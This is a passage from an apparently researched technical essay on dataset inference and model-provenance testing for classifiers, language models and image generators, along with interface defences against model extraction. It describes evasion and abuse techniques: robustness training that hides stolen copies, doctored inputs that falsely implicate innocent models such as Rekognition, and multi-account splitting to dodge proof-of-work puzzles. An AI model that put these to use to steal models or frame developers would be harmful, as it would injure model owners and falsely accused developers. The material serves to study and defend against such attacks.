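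These figures depend heavily on *D*. With the 900 noise features that Maini and colleagues assumed, 10,000 examples would reduce the rate to about one in a million. Szyller and colleagues reply that *D* has to be small, because too many noisy features hide a weak signal and make the classifier useless. For the weak signals they consider, accuracy is at most Φ(10/√*D*), which is 62% for *D* = 1,000 and 99.9% for *D* = 10. But a classifier can reach 99.9% only at the lowest noise level they allow. At the noise level in their own example, the maximum for *D* = 10 is 59%, so their argument covers a narrow set of cases.

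The linear theory also assumes a verifier who balances false accusations against missed copies, whereas in Maini and colleagues' definition, the owner first limits false accusations. In the example above, an owner who set that limit at 1% would accuse 1% of innocent models and detect only about 9% of stolen ones. The theory therefore predicts that a careful owner will miss copies, but it doesn't predict p-values of 10<sup>−8</sup> against innocent models.

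The second explanation, for deep networks, starts from a generalisation bound, a limit on how far a model's performance on new data can fall below its performance on the training data. Szyller and colleagues use this bound to argue that two models trained on different samples from the same source will have nearly the same average margins with probability at least one half. They conclude that the test will produce false positives at least half the time.

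A bound of this kind is too loose to support that conclusion. It is supposed to limit a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway, but the bound itself can be well above 1. To calculate part of it, you multiply the squared norms of all the layers, divide by the number of training examples, and take the square root. A layer's norm here is the most it can stretch its input. For ten layers with a norm of 2 and 50,000 examples, this part alone comes to about 4.6, and the factors for depth and width make the bound larger still.

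The proof also treats each model as one shared set of weights plus a random change, chosen to be small enough for the margins to agree. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since separately trained models end up with weights that are far apart, as Fang and colleagues found. The theorem compares two models on one input, whereas dataset inference compares two groups of inputs on one model. If the models were indistinguishable, the CIFAR-100 experiment wouldn't have given effects of 1.80 and 0.32.

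### What the experiment leaves unexplained

The experiment is much better evidence than either theory, but its result is puzzling because the competitor's model was trained on neither the private half nor the held-out images. If both sets were drawn at random from one source, the model's margins on them should be equal on average. A gap that persists over five random splits must have some other cause.

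One possibility is that the two groups differ slightly, because the private examples came from CIFAR-10's training file and the held-out ones from its test file. Another is that the regressor learned to recognise particular pictures. Some pictures are easy for any model to classify and have wide margins whether or not the model trained on them. If the verifier tests the suspect with the same pictures the owner used to fit the regressor, as in the version Liu and colleagues describe, a high score may reflect the choice of pictures.

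An experiment could separate these causes by drawing both groups from one shuffled pool and testing on images that were not used to fit the regressor. Szyller and colleagues came closest when they added some of the competitor's images to the regressor's training data. The effect fell from 1.14 to 0.83, but the p-value was still about 10<sup>−11</sup>. Increasing the regressor's layers from two to four gave an effect of 0.84 and a p-value of 10<sup>−7</sup>. They describe the problem as open.

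The Toronto authors gave feedback on the paper, according to its acknowledgements. Their group's test for encoders has no regressor and requires a random split of the data, so it avoids both suspected causes. When Xie and colleagues retested it, it made no false accusations but missed most of the real cases.

If the cause turns out to be the similarity of the data itself, an owner can rely on the test only when nobody else has data like theirs. ModelBest might meet that condition with its scans of the Bamboo Slips, but two banks that buy synthetic records from the same vendor would not.

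### Copies that escape

Dataset inference also misses copies that a thief has trained to keep their answers when the input changes slightly. This robustness training widens the margins around all inputs, which shrinks the gap between private and held-out examples. Szyller and colleagues trained such models directly on the stolen data, which should be the easiest theft to detect, but the effect fell from about 1.6 to 0.1 on both datasets, with p-values of 0.15 and 0.43.

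The thief loses 6 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, but might recover part of this by training on more data. A thief who has the weights but too little data to train with may not be able to use this method. Szyller and colleagues tried to expose the copies by letting Blind Walk add noise for up to 200 steps instead of 50. This didn't help, and on CIFAR-10 it made the result for the innocent model less stable. They didn't test MinGD.

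Developers also train for robustness for legitimate reasons, so a court can't treat it as a sign of guilt.

### Repairs that mark or subtract

Li and colleagues proposed teaching the model a feature that no competitor's model would learn by accident. The owner repaints 10% of the training images in a style such as oil painting, without changing their labels. A second classifier then checks whether the suspect model has learned the style. On CIFAR-10 this gave p-values of 10<sup>−4</sup> or less for every type of copy and 1.00 for an independent model. But the owner has to alter the images before training, so the method loses one of the main advantages of dataset inference.

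The method also works badly for fine-tuned models. Zhu and colleagues tested a later version and got a p-value of 0.55 for an exact copy of a fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model classified only 18% of the repainted images correctly, against 88% for a model trained from scratch, so it had hardly learned the style.

Their own method tries to subtract whatever any model would learn from similar data. The owner makes two reference models. One is the owner's model after further training that spoils what it had learned from its best-learned examples. The other is a fresh model, fine-tuned from the same base without the half of the examples that the owner's model had learned best. The owner looks for behaviour that the owner's model shows and the reference models don't. This addresses the right problem, but in the main ImageNet experiment the independent model had learned a different set of 200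 classes. Training the two models on separate halves of one dataset would be a harder test, and the original method failed it.

### An accuser who cheats

The discussion so far assumes that the accuser is honest. Liu and colleagues studied what a dishonest accuser could do with 11 watermarking schemes and 5 fingerprinting schemes. Fingerprinting schemes identify a model by how it naturally behaves, and Liu and colleagues count dataset inference as one of them. In every scheme, the accuser supplies a set of inputs and a judge looks at how the suspect model responds.

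A cheating accuser can make an innocent model look stolen, because the schemes assume that only a stolen model will respond in the incriminating way. The accuser can submit slightly altered images that fool most models built for the same task. In dataset inference, the accuser alters the private examples so that almost any model has wide margins on them. The accuser needs data similar to the suspect's training data, so developers with rare data are safer.

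Liu and colleagues tested false claims against six of the schemes. With a threshold midway between the scores of innocent models and real copies, the claims succeeded against all six on every dataset. Most also succeeded at the strictest threshold. Preparing the inputs took 9 to 19 minutes on one GPU, not counting the time to train a few practice models.

One target was Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, which outsiders could only query. Dataset inference with unaltered CelebA photographs gave an effect of 0.0, so Amazon had probably not trained on them. With doctored photographs, the effect was 99.9%.

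Prior commitment limits such claims. The accuser has to publish a dated fingerprint of their model and the test inputs, and the judge rejects the claim if the suspect's developer has an earlier date. This stops anyone from adding a watermark to a rival's released model and then claiming it, or from tailoring the inputs to that model. It doesn't stop an accuser from using inputs that fool nearly every model, including models trained later.

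A judge can catch those inputs by training a few independent models and running the accuser's test on them. If all of them test as stolen, the accuser's result is not evidence of theft. This check depends on the date, because an accuser who had already seen the suspect model could craft inputs that fool only that model. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp. Li and colleagues had suggested an official institute where companies would register a fingerprint of every commercial model's weights.

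The judge could also generate the inputs for most fingerprinting schemes, but this doesn't protect dataset inference, because the accuser may have altered the whole dataset in advance. *FIT-Print* (2025) later found that three more fingerprinting methods allowed false claims. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can also compute its natural fingerprint and claim to be the owner. *iSeal* (2025) therefore has the developer embed a fingerprint and the judge assign the queries.

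### Controls a court should demand

The most important control is a set of independent models trained on similar data, and a p-value from dataset inference can't replace it. The p-value indicates how often another draw of examples would give such a large gap on this one model, while a court needs to know how often an innocent model would give such a gap. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, illustrate the difference with a text that half of all models predict well without having seen it. If the suspect is one of those models, comparing the text with other unseen texts would suggest a false positive rate of zero, although the true rate is 50%.

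If the court's expert trains *m* independent models that are truly comparable to an innocent suspect, the suspect is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it will score above all of them with probability 1/(*m* + 1). *DIPBox* (2026) explains this for a related test on copied datasets. With one control, as in each of the main experiments of 2021, the probability is 50%. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 controls, and reducing it to 1% takes 99. Liu and colleagues needed 18 minutes to train an independent CIFAR-10 model, so 99 would take about 30 hours on one GPU. For a large language model, training even one control is prohibitively expensive.

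The controls have to resemble what an innocent competitor would have built. They need data from the same kind of source but with different examples, and the same base model if the suspect model was fine-tuned from one. In *DIPBox*, the five false positives at the default setting came from the independent datasets closest to the original, so less similar controls would not have revealed them. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag near neighbours of training examples. An accused developer should be allowed to run the test on such neighbours in front of the judge.

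The expert should also run the test on known copies. If the copies' scores overlap with those of the independent models, as they did for Liu and colleagues, the test can't decide the case.

Another control, which requires no new models, is to take two groups of examples that the suspect model can't have seen and run the test as if one group were private. Any significant result means the groups differ or the procedure is faulty. The real test should start from the kind of random split that the encoder test requires, and the regressor shouldn't have seen any of the examples. Tests on text depend just as heavily on a matched held-out set, according to *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026).

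An owner who plans ahead can do without control models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher add a random nine-digit number to each article. If a developer later trains a model on the article, the model should assign that number a higher probability than the alternatives. If the publisher drew the number at random from a list of 1,000, a model that wasn't trained on it would have at most a 1% chance of ranking it among the ten most probable, however the model was built.

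The court should fix the threshold before anyone runs the test, and treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further. *LiteGuard* (2026) recommends this for ownership tests in general, since any of them can wrongly implicate an innocent developer. If the result is positive, the court should then order the accused developer to produce the training log, which an innocent developer has good reason to have kept.

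## Applying the test to language models and image generators

Dataset inference for classifiers relies on prediction margins, which have no equivalent for text. At each position in a passage, a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. It does not assign the passage to a class, so there is no class boundary from which to measure a distance. The tester also cannot shift a passage by a tiny amount, because changing even one letter can produce a different word.

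The tester can instead measure how well the model predicts the passage. For *N* tokens, the average loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

and the perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Training on a passage usually lowers its perplexity a little. But clichés and legal boilerplate have low perplexity in any model, so researchers have devised other membership scores that try to correct for this.

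| Membership score | What the tester computes |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | How well the model predicts the whole passage |
| Min-K% | The loss on only the *K*% of tokens that the model found least likely |
| Perturbation | Perplexity compared with that of an altered copy, for example one with typos or synonyms |
| Reference model | Loss compared with that of another model that hasn't seen the passage |
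| Compression | Perplexity relative to the passage's size after compression |

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Dataset Inference* that no single score works on every kind of text. They tested the Pythia models on the Pile, the public text collection EleutherAI used to train them. Each of the Pile's 20 subsets has a training part and a validation part from the same source, and the models never trained on the validation part. The researchers judged each score by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training passage above a random unused one, so guessing gives 0.5. Min-K%, a leading score at the time, had an AUC of about 0.5 on Wikipedia and about 0.4 on scientific papers.

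### From 52 scores to one p-value

"LLM Dataset Inference" combines many weak scores over many passages. In its running example, a novelist suspects that a developer trained on her books and takes the case to an arbiter.

1. The novelist supplies published passages, which form the suspect set, and comparable passages that nobody else has seen, such as rejected drafts. The drafts are the held-out set.
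2. The arbiter splits each set into two parts, A and B.
3. The arbiter runs the A parts through the model and computes 52 scores for each passage, many of them variants of those in the table. The scores are put on a common scale, and the most extreme values are replaced with the average.
4. A linear regression learns how much weight to give each score. Its target is 0 for published passages and 1 for drafts.
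5. The arbiter applies these weights to the B parts and runs a one-sided t-test of whether the published passages have a lower average than the drafts.
6. The arbiter repeats this with ten random splits and combines the p-values.

The regression is needed because different scores work on different text. For example, perturbation scores mattered for general web pages, while perplexity mattered for pages that Reddit users had linked to. Testing on the B parts is just as important, because with 52 scores a regression can find some combination that separates almost any two groups. Using the B parts also avoids a suspected fault of the classifier version, whose regressor could be tested on pictures it had already seen.

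The formula for combining the ten p-values is

$$p = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10} (1 - p_i)$$

The combined p-value is never smaller than the largest of the ten. Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, so the paper's threshold of 0.1 is about as strict as requiring 0.01 on every split. But the formula makes results for models that weren't trained on the data look more reassuring than they are, since ten p-values of 0.07 combine to 0.52.

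With 1,000 passages from each part, the test detected the training data in all 20 subsets on the Pythia model with 12 billion weights. Many p-values were below 10<sup>−30</sup>. For more than half the subsets, about 100 passages were enough. Detection was easier with larger models and with models trained on data that still contained duplicates, probably because both memorise more.

Maini and colleagues checked for false positives by splitting each validation part in two and treating one half as the suspect set. They found none, although they report the p-values as above 0.5 in one place and only above 0.1 in another. Twenty comparisons without a false positive are still compatible with an actual rate of up to 14%. These comparisons also used half as much data, which made a spurious difference harder to detect.

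The arbiter needs the model's loss on text it chooses, but many public interfaces return only generated text. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that needs only generated text. The tester fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the disputed data and checks how its output on the rest changes. The method worked on open models and models behind an interface, but the tester needs permission to fine-tune the suspect model.

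### When the held-out set differs

The reliability of the result depends on how closely the two sets match. Suppose a newspaper tests a model trained in 2022 by comparing 200 of its articles from 2019 with 200 from 2024. The model predicts the newer articles less well because they mention people and products that were not in its training data. If the average loss is 3.0 on the older articles and 3.3 on the newer ones, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each group, the difference is five standard errors and the p-value is below one in a million. The model could produce this result even if it had trained on none of the newspaper's articles, because it learned about 2019 from other sources.

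Maini and colleagues showed that WikiMIA, a published benchmark, had this fault. It compares Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 with articles about events after 2023, and Min-K% separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7. They then replaced the older articles with Wikipedia passages from the Pile's validation set, which Pythia had never trained on. The AUC was still 0.7, so Min-K% was detecting the age of the text.

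Matching the dates of the suspect and held-out texts isn't enough to prevent false positives. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450. They then ran the 2024 test on posts the model had not seen, using other unseen posts as the held-out set. The test falsely indicated that the developer had used the suspect posts, with a p-value of 0.002 when they took five passages from each post and below 0.001 when they took more.

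Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in topic from post to post. The test probably makes the problem worse by treating passages from the same post as independent. If 20 posts supply 25 passages each, the t-test counts 500 independent observations, although they cover only 20 topics. Passages from one post can also land in both A and B, so the regression can learn a topic from one part and recognise it in the other. Keeping each post whole and counting it once should reduce the error, but the author would then need many more posts.

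A dishonest author could exploit this weakness by choosing held-out passages that differ from the published ones. The arbiter therefore has to examine how the author chose the held-out passages.

### Telling the groups apart without the model

One way to examine the two sets is to try to separate them without the suspect model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did this for eight collections that researchers had used to evaluate membership inference. They looked for dates, counted words or searched for telltale phrases, and these simple methods beat the best published attack on all eight, even though the attacks could query a trained model. The table shows five of the comparisons.

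| Used in training / not used | Measure | Best published attack | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events before 2017 / after 2023 | Detected at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books GPT-3 had memorised / books from 2023 onwards | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Scientific papers up to February 2023 / from March 2023 | Detected at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers from February 2023 / from March 2023 | Detected at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
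| Image captions in English / translated into English | Detected at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The test in the third row used only the years of the works each paper cited. A paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later was probably old enough to be in the training data, and this rule produced no false accusations. Even a one-month gap was detectable, because papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a marker for a conference with a deadline that month.

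These results don't prove that the published attacks extract nothing from the model, but such comparisons can't show that the attacks extract anything. A court could require the same check before accepting a held-out set, and it should reject the two sets if a classifier that never queries the suspect model can separate them. Passing the check isn't sufficient, though. With five passages per post, Zhao and colleagues' text classifier had an AUC of 52% on the blog posts, close to guessing, but dataset inference still made a false accusation.

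### An error rate that nobody can measure

Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference can't prove a model was trained on a given work, even if the method's scores improve. Its false positive rate depends on how models trained without the disputed work would behave. For a closed model, an outsider couldn't train those comparison models even with unlimited money, because they don't know the rest of the training data or the procedure.

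They apply the argument to dataset inference with a thought experiment. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could equally well have published "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it had trained on reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia. Publishing a book changes what other people write, so the unpublished version is no longer comparable to the published one and can't serve as held-out text, even though the name was chosen at random.

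This objection is strongest for famous works. A report that few people have read has little influence on other web pages, though its drafts may still differ from the final version in quality and completeness.

Another suggestion is to compare texts from just before and just after the date when the developer stopped collecting data. This reduces differences in topic between the two groups, but it tests only texts from a narrow period. The developer may also have copied a website a year before that date. None of the tested texts from that site would then be in the training data, even if older ones were.

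The argument is sound for closed models, so a small p-value from such a test shouldn't decide a case.

### Planting random text

An accuser can know the test's false positive rate if they add the randomness to the data themselves. They can do this with a canary, a planted string that carries no useful information. The random number from the previous section, which a publisher adds to an article and later ranks against the alternatives, is a canary. The publisher could hide it in a web page's code, where a program collecting data would find it but few readers would. If people copied the canary to other sites, the false positive rate would apply to the claim that the developer had used either the original or a copy, so a positive result wouldn't show which.

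A number that appears once in the training data may barely affect a model's predictions, but the publisher can pool the results for many numbers. Suppose 400 articles each contain a number drawn at random from a fresh list of 1,000, and each number is ranked within its list, starting from the one the model gives the highest probability. If the model was not trained on the articles, the expected average rank is the 50th percentile, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. An average at the 46th percentile would give a p-value of about 0.003. This is dataset inference with the unused numbers as the held-out set, which is certain to match because the publisher chose the numbers at random.

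A developer who strips hidden text from web pages would remove the canaries. A watermark in the text itself is harder to strip. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favors the green ones when writing. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, a passage that would be expected to contain about 9 green words contains 28, which would happen by chance about 7 times in 10<sup>14</sup>. A model trained on such text picks up a weaker form of this preference, which can be detected even if only 5% of its training text carries the watermark. But the method normally relies on a language model to choose the words, which most novelists wouldn't accept.

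Verbatim extraction works for texts already published. If a short prompt makes the model reproduce about 50 tokens of distinctive text, coincidence is a poor explanation, because even with only two plausible choices at each token there would be 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, possible versions. Plaintiffs in copyright lawsuits have typically relied on this kind of evidence. The passage has to be one that other websites don't quote, since otherwise the model could have learned it from them. A summary is much weaker evidence, because a model can learn to summarise a book from its Wikipedia page alone.

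### Generating the held-out set

Most authors have neither planted canaries nor kept suitable drafts, so Zhao and colleagues generate the held-out set from the disputed text. They cut the text into sequences of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and fine-tune a language model with 8 billion weights on most of them. The model then generates a new ending for each remaining sequence, given its beginning. The real endings form the suspect set, and the generated ones form the held-out set.

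Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the text worked badly. A text classifier separated the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 99%, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". For the generated endings, the AUC was 52.2%.

Even that small difference can cause false accusations, so the method corrects for it. One classifier predicts whether an ending is real or generated from the text alone. A second also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the scores help, the suspect model was probably trained on the real endings, and a t-test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Without this correction, the test gave a positive result whether or not the model had been trained on the text.

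On the blog posts, the p-value was 0.01 for posts used in training and 0.13 for unused ones. Zhao and colleagues also tested a Pythia model with 1 billion weights on 16 subsets of the Pile, using 1,000 real and 1,000 generated endings for each. The p-values were at most 0.04 for training data and at least 0.06 for unused data. At their threshold of 0.05, the test made no errors, but the gap is narrow. They write that every unused set had a p-value above 0.1, but their table lists four between 0.06 and 0.09. At the threshold of 0.1 used in 2024, the test would have wrongly identified those four as training data.

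The tester needs the suspect model's token probabilities but doesn't need unpublished drafts. The method still can't establish that a model was trained on the Harry Potter books, because a model trained on fan sites instead may also assign a higher probability to the real ending than to an invented one.

### Using the order of the training data

Developers usually shuffle their training data, and the resulting random order can serve as evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to test whether one language model derives from another. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation fades during training. A model therefore gives slightly higher probabilities to passages it saw late, and a fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern.

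The owner measures the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to passages from the owner's training run, then computes the rank correlation between those probabilities and the passages' positions in the run. If the suspect model is independent of the run, its probabilities can't depend on how the owner shuffled the data, so the expected correlation is zero. This gives an exact p-value even if both developers trained on the same text. The test meets Zhang and colleagues' objection, but only for an owner's claim that the suspect model derives from their own. A novelist can't use it, because she doesn't know the order in which a developer used her books.

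The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the owner needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages is only one standard error from zero and could easily be due to chance. Over a million passages, the same correlation is ten standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 10<sup>−23</sup>. Subtracting an independent model's predictions removes much of the natural variation between passages and cuts the number of queries needed about tenfold.

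Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 published models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, that others had derived from Pythia or OLMo, another open family. The p-value was at most 10<sup>−8</sup> for all but six. The test failed worst on three small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. It usually used 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. The method also works when an interface returns only text, because the owner can estimate the probabilities from the answers. It also revealed that one Pythia model, labelled as trained on the version of the Pile without duplicates, had almost certainly been trained on the original version.

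The owner must have fixed the training order before seeing the suspect model, though the order doesn't have to be secret. Otherwise a dishonest owner could sort the passages by the probabilities the suspect model gives them and present the result as the training order. A dated proof-of-learning log prevents this, as long as the owner can show that the order was random, for example by deriving it from a committed seed. A new model trained on the same data in a published order would also show a correlation, so a positive result doesn't always mean that someone copied the weights.

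If the owner has only text that a suspect model wrote, such as posts from a social media account, they can repeat the last few per cent of the original model's training with the data reshuffled, then check whether the original assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. With OLMo models of 7 billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the middle half of the p-values ranged from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 0.06. In tests on toy models, the method stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1% as many documents as the original training used. A version without retraining counts phrases shared with each training batch, but it needed 1.28 million tokens of text to reach a median p-value of 0.025.

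### Comparing two sets of weights

If both models' weights are available, the owner doesn't need the training data. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the random starting weights instead. Each layer contains many units whose numbering is arbitrary. If two models started from separate random draws, there is no reason for unit 17 in one to resemble unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their numbering.

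The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then checks whether the two units in each pair have the same index. With five units, all the indices would match by chance in one of 120 cases if the models were independent. Real layers have thousands of units, so the p-values can be extremely small.

Zhu and colleagues compared every pair among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. All 69 related pairs had p-values below about 10<sup>−308</sup>, too small for the computer to represent. The developers of one related model had copied the weights and then trained it on another 750 billion tokens. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. By that measure, one model derived from Llama 2 was further from it than two independent models were.

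The same reasoning offers a simple check on the 96.8% similarity that Ko reported between Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air. Anyone could shuffle one model's LayerNorm parameters and recompute the similarity. If it stayed near 96.8%, the original score would reflect only that the two models' parameters are similar in magnitude.

A thief can defeat the basic test by renumbering the units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that compares two sets of weights belonging to the same units. The thief has to renumber both sets in the same way to keep the model working, so the matches in one set should agree with those in the other. The test's output isn't an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 pairs of independent models, and the test identified every related pair. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers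 from scratch, and it showed which Llama 3.1 layers Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

Neither test detects distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers starts from its own random weights. The tests couldn't settle the accusation that Kimi K3 was distilled from Fable, even if both models' weights were available.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses model outputs to infer which of several candidate models a suspect model derives from. The method tests whether all the candidates are equally far from the suspect model. If they aren't, it picks out the closest and repeats the test on the rest. This can narrow a search, but two independent models trained on similar data may also be unusually close.

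### Image generators

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. During training, the program adds noise to a real picture and the model learns to predict that noise. The test uses the prediction error as it uses loss for text, because the error tends to be slightly smaller for training images. It works best with a moderate amount of noise, since the prediction task is easy for any picture when there is too little and too hard when there is too much.

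A single image gives very weak evidence of whether a model was trained on it. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) tested four existing scores on eight large models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the scores detected between 1.0% and 2.2% of training images on average, compared with 1% for guessing.

Their own method for images follows the same plan as the one for text. An artist gives an arbiter published images and unpublished ones of the same kind. The arbiter computes the four scores and three new kinds of score, uses some of the images to train a small model that combines them, and runs a t-test on the rest. For one of the new scores, the arbiter finds the 20% of the picture's internal values that most affect the error, replaces them with noise, and measures how well the model restores them, which it does better for training images.

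As few as 70 images were enough for a p-value below 0.01. The test also worked when the developer had used only some of the images, and it produced no false positives in the experiments. However, the experiments used the standard splits of public datasets, whose training and held-out images match much more closely than an artist's published and unpublished files would. Dubiński and colleagues suggest using sketches as the unpublished set, but sketches are easy to distinguish from finished pictures. An earlier attempt by Dubiński to build a matched set produced the image captions that Das and colleagues separated into training and non-training data without a model.

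The arbiter also needs more access than a paying customer normally gets. The basic scores require the model's noise predictions for chosen images at chosen noise levels, and the restoration score requires the model's gradients. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) applies the approach to models that generate sound, with the same threshold of 0.01.

Łapacz and colleagues developed a method to estimate how much of a collection a developer used, and it needs no unpublished images. They make substitutes by repainting each disputed picture with an image generator. The generator has to be a different type from the suspect model, because a diffusion model processes another diffusion model's pictures unusually easily. They also pass the original pictures through the generator's compression step, so that both groups have the same digital artefacts.

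The membership scores of the disputed pictures are then a mixture:

$$p_{\text{disputed}}(s) = \pi \, p_{\text{used}}(s) + (1 - \pi) \, p_{\text{unused}}(s)$$

Here *s* is a score and π is the share of the pictures that the developer used. The repainted pictures show what scores unused pictures get, and a standard statistical method estimates π from how far the disputed pictures' scores differ from that pattern. For a generator with 1.5 billion weights, the estimates were off by about 6 percentage points on average. Testing 1,000 pictures took 42.5 minutes on one A100 chip, whereas training a single comparison model for an earlier method would have taken more than 1,500 hours.

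Łapacz and colleagues exclude the case in which the developer used none of the pictures and leave it to ordinary dataset inference. An artist therefore has to prove that the developer used some of the pictures before estimating how many, and that proof still requires a matched held-out set.

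## Making a model costly to copy through its interface

Owners can test a suspect model only after the copier has it, but they can also act earlier, while the copier is still sending queries. Copiers and customers use the same interface, so most measures that hinder copiers also hinder customers. If an owner makes every answer shorter or less precise, for example, paying users get a worse product.

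*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022), from Papernot's group, proposes an interface that holds back each answer until the user's computer has solved a puzzle. The puzzles get harder as a user's queries reveal more about the model, but the answers don't become less accurate.

### A puzzle before every answer

1. The owner divides the training data into parts and trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each. The experiments used 50 or 250 teachers.
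2. When a query arrives, the teachers vote on the answer. If nearly all of them agree, no single part of the data decided the result, so the answer reveals little. A close vote has a high privacy cost.
3. The owner adds this cost to the user's running total and compares it with the total expected of an ordinary user after the same number of queries.
4. The owner converts the difference into a puzzle of matching difficulty.
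5. The user's computer solves the puzzle, the server checks the solution, and the user receives the answer.

The privacy cost depends on how easily random noise could change the result of the vote. The probability that it would is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq i^*} \operatorname{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*} - n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of votes for class *i*, *i*\* is the winning class, σ is the size of the noise, and erfc is a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the winning class's lead grows. With 250 teachers and σ = 10, a vote of 130 to 120 gives a probability of 24%, and a vote of 150 to 100 gives 0.02%.

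The puzzle is a version of HashCash, which Bitcoin mining also uses. The server sends a string, and the user's computer tries different endings until the hash of the string and ending together starts with *k* zero bits. Each bit of a hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so this takes 2<sup>*k*</sup> tries on average, and each extra zero doubles the expected work. At a million tries per second, 20 zeros take about one second on average and 30 take 18 minutes. The server can check the solution with one hash. Solving times vary by chance, and about one user in 20 will wait more than three times the average.

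Dziedzic and colleagues set the puzzle time to 1.0075<sup>*x*</sup>, where *x* is the gap between the user's total cost and the expected total. Every 93 units of excess cost therefore double the time and add one zero bit to the puzzle. Taken literally, this formula would make the final puzzle in one of their attacks on MNIST take 22 years, so the experiments must have capped the difficulty or used another scale. Dziedzic and colleagues also ignore the sign of the gap, so a user who reveals less than expected gets harder puzzles too.

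The table shows the total time in seconds without and with the puzzles. The ordinary user sent between 9,000 and 24,000 queries.

| Who is asking | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 74 → 84 | 833 → 859 | 148 → 182 |
| Copier with unrelated pictures | 74 → 21,283 | 833 → 33,413 | 148 → 23,921 |
| Copier with a few real pictures and altered versions | 74 → 91 | 833 → 6,424 | 148 → 200 |
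| Copier with synthetic pictures | 14,375 → 276,904 | 68,355 → 330,769 | 322,000 → 2,950,000 |
| Copier with 8,000 real pictures (MixMatch) | 59 → 67 | 278 → 286 | 132 → 163 |

Ordinary users waited 3% to 23% longer, while copiers who sent unrelated pictures waited 40 to 289 times as long. But MixMatch, in the last row, is a serious problem for the defence. It is a training method that learns from both labelled and unlabelled examples. A copier using it sends ordinary pictures of the right kind, so the copier waits no longer than an ordinary user. It also produced the most accurate copies in the table (99.5%, 97.2% and 91.7%). In a further test with a different cost measure, a copier needed only 100 queries and less than a second to make a copy that classified 98% of MNIST digits correctly.

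A copier without such pictures can look for unrelated ones that happen to require little work per query. Dziedzic and colleagues tested a copier who knew exactly how much work each query would require. On SVHN, querying 25,000 ImageNet pictures chosen this way took 254 seconds, about the same as for an ordinary user, and produced a copy with 88% accuracy. Randomly chosen ones took nearly three days. A real copier would find it hard to predict the work required, because calculating it takes the owner's training data.

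An attacker can more easily avoid long puzzles by using many accounts. The excess that led to the 22-year puzzle was about 2,725 units on one account. Spread over 100 accounts, it would be about 27 units on each, which would lengthen the puzzles by only 22%. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the owner could base each puzzle's difficulty on the individual query instead of a running total, but they left this for future work.

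The extra computing time also costs little. In the main experiments, a copier who sent 30,000 unrelated pictures to the CIFAR-10 model needed 24 hours with the puzzles and eight minutes without them. That adds $1.20 at an assumed five cents per hour of processor time.

### A mark that a copy inherits

An owner who can't stop the copying can still try to make the copy identifiable. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) first explains why an ordinary watermark is lost in copying. Suppose a model takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if they add up to more than 1. As a watermark, the owner also trains it to answer 1 whenever the second number is −1, which no customer would send. A copier queries the model with ordinary pairs and trains a copy on the answers. The copy handles ordinary pairs correctly, but it answers 0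 when the second number is −1 because its training data contained no examples of the exception.

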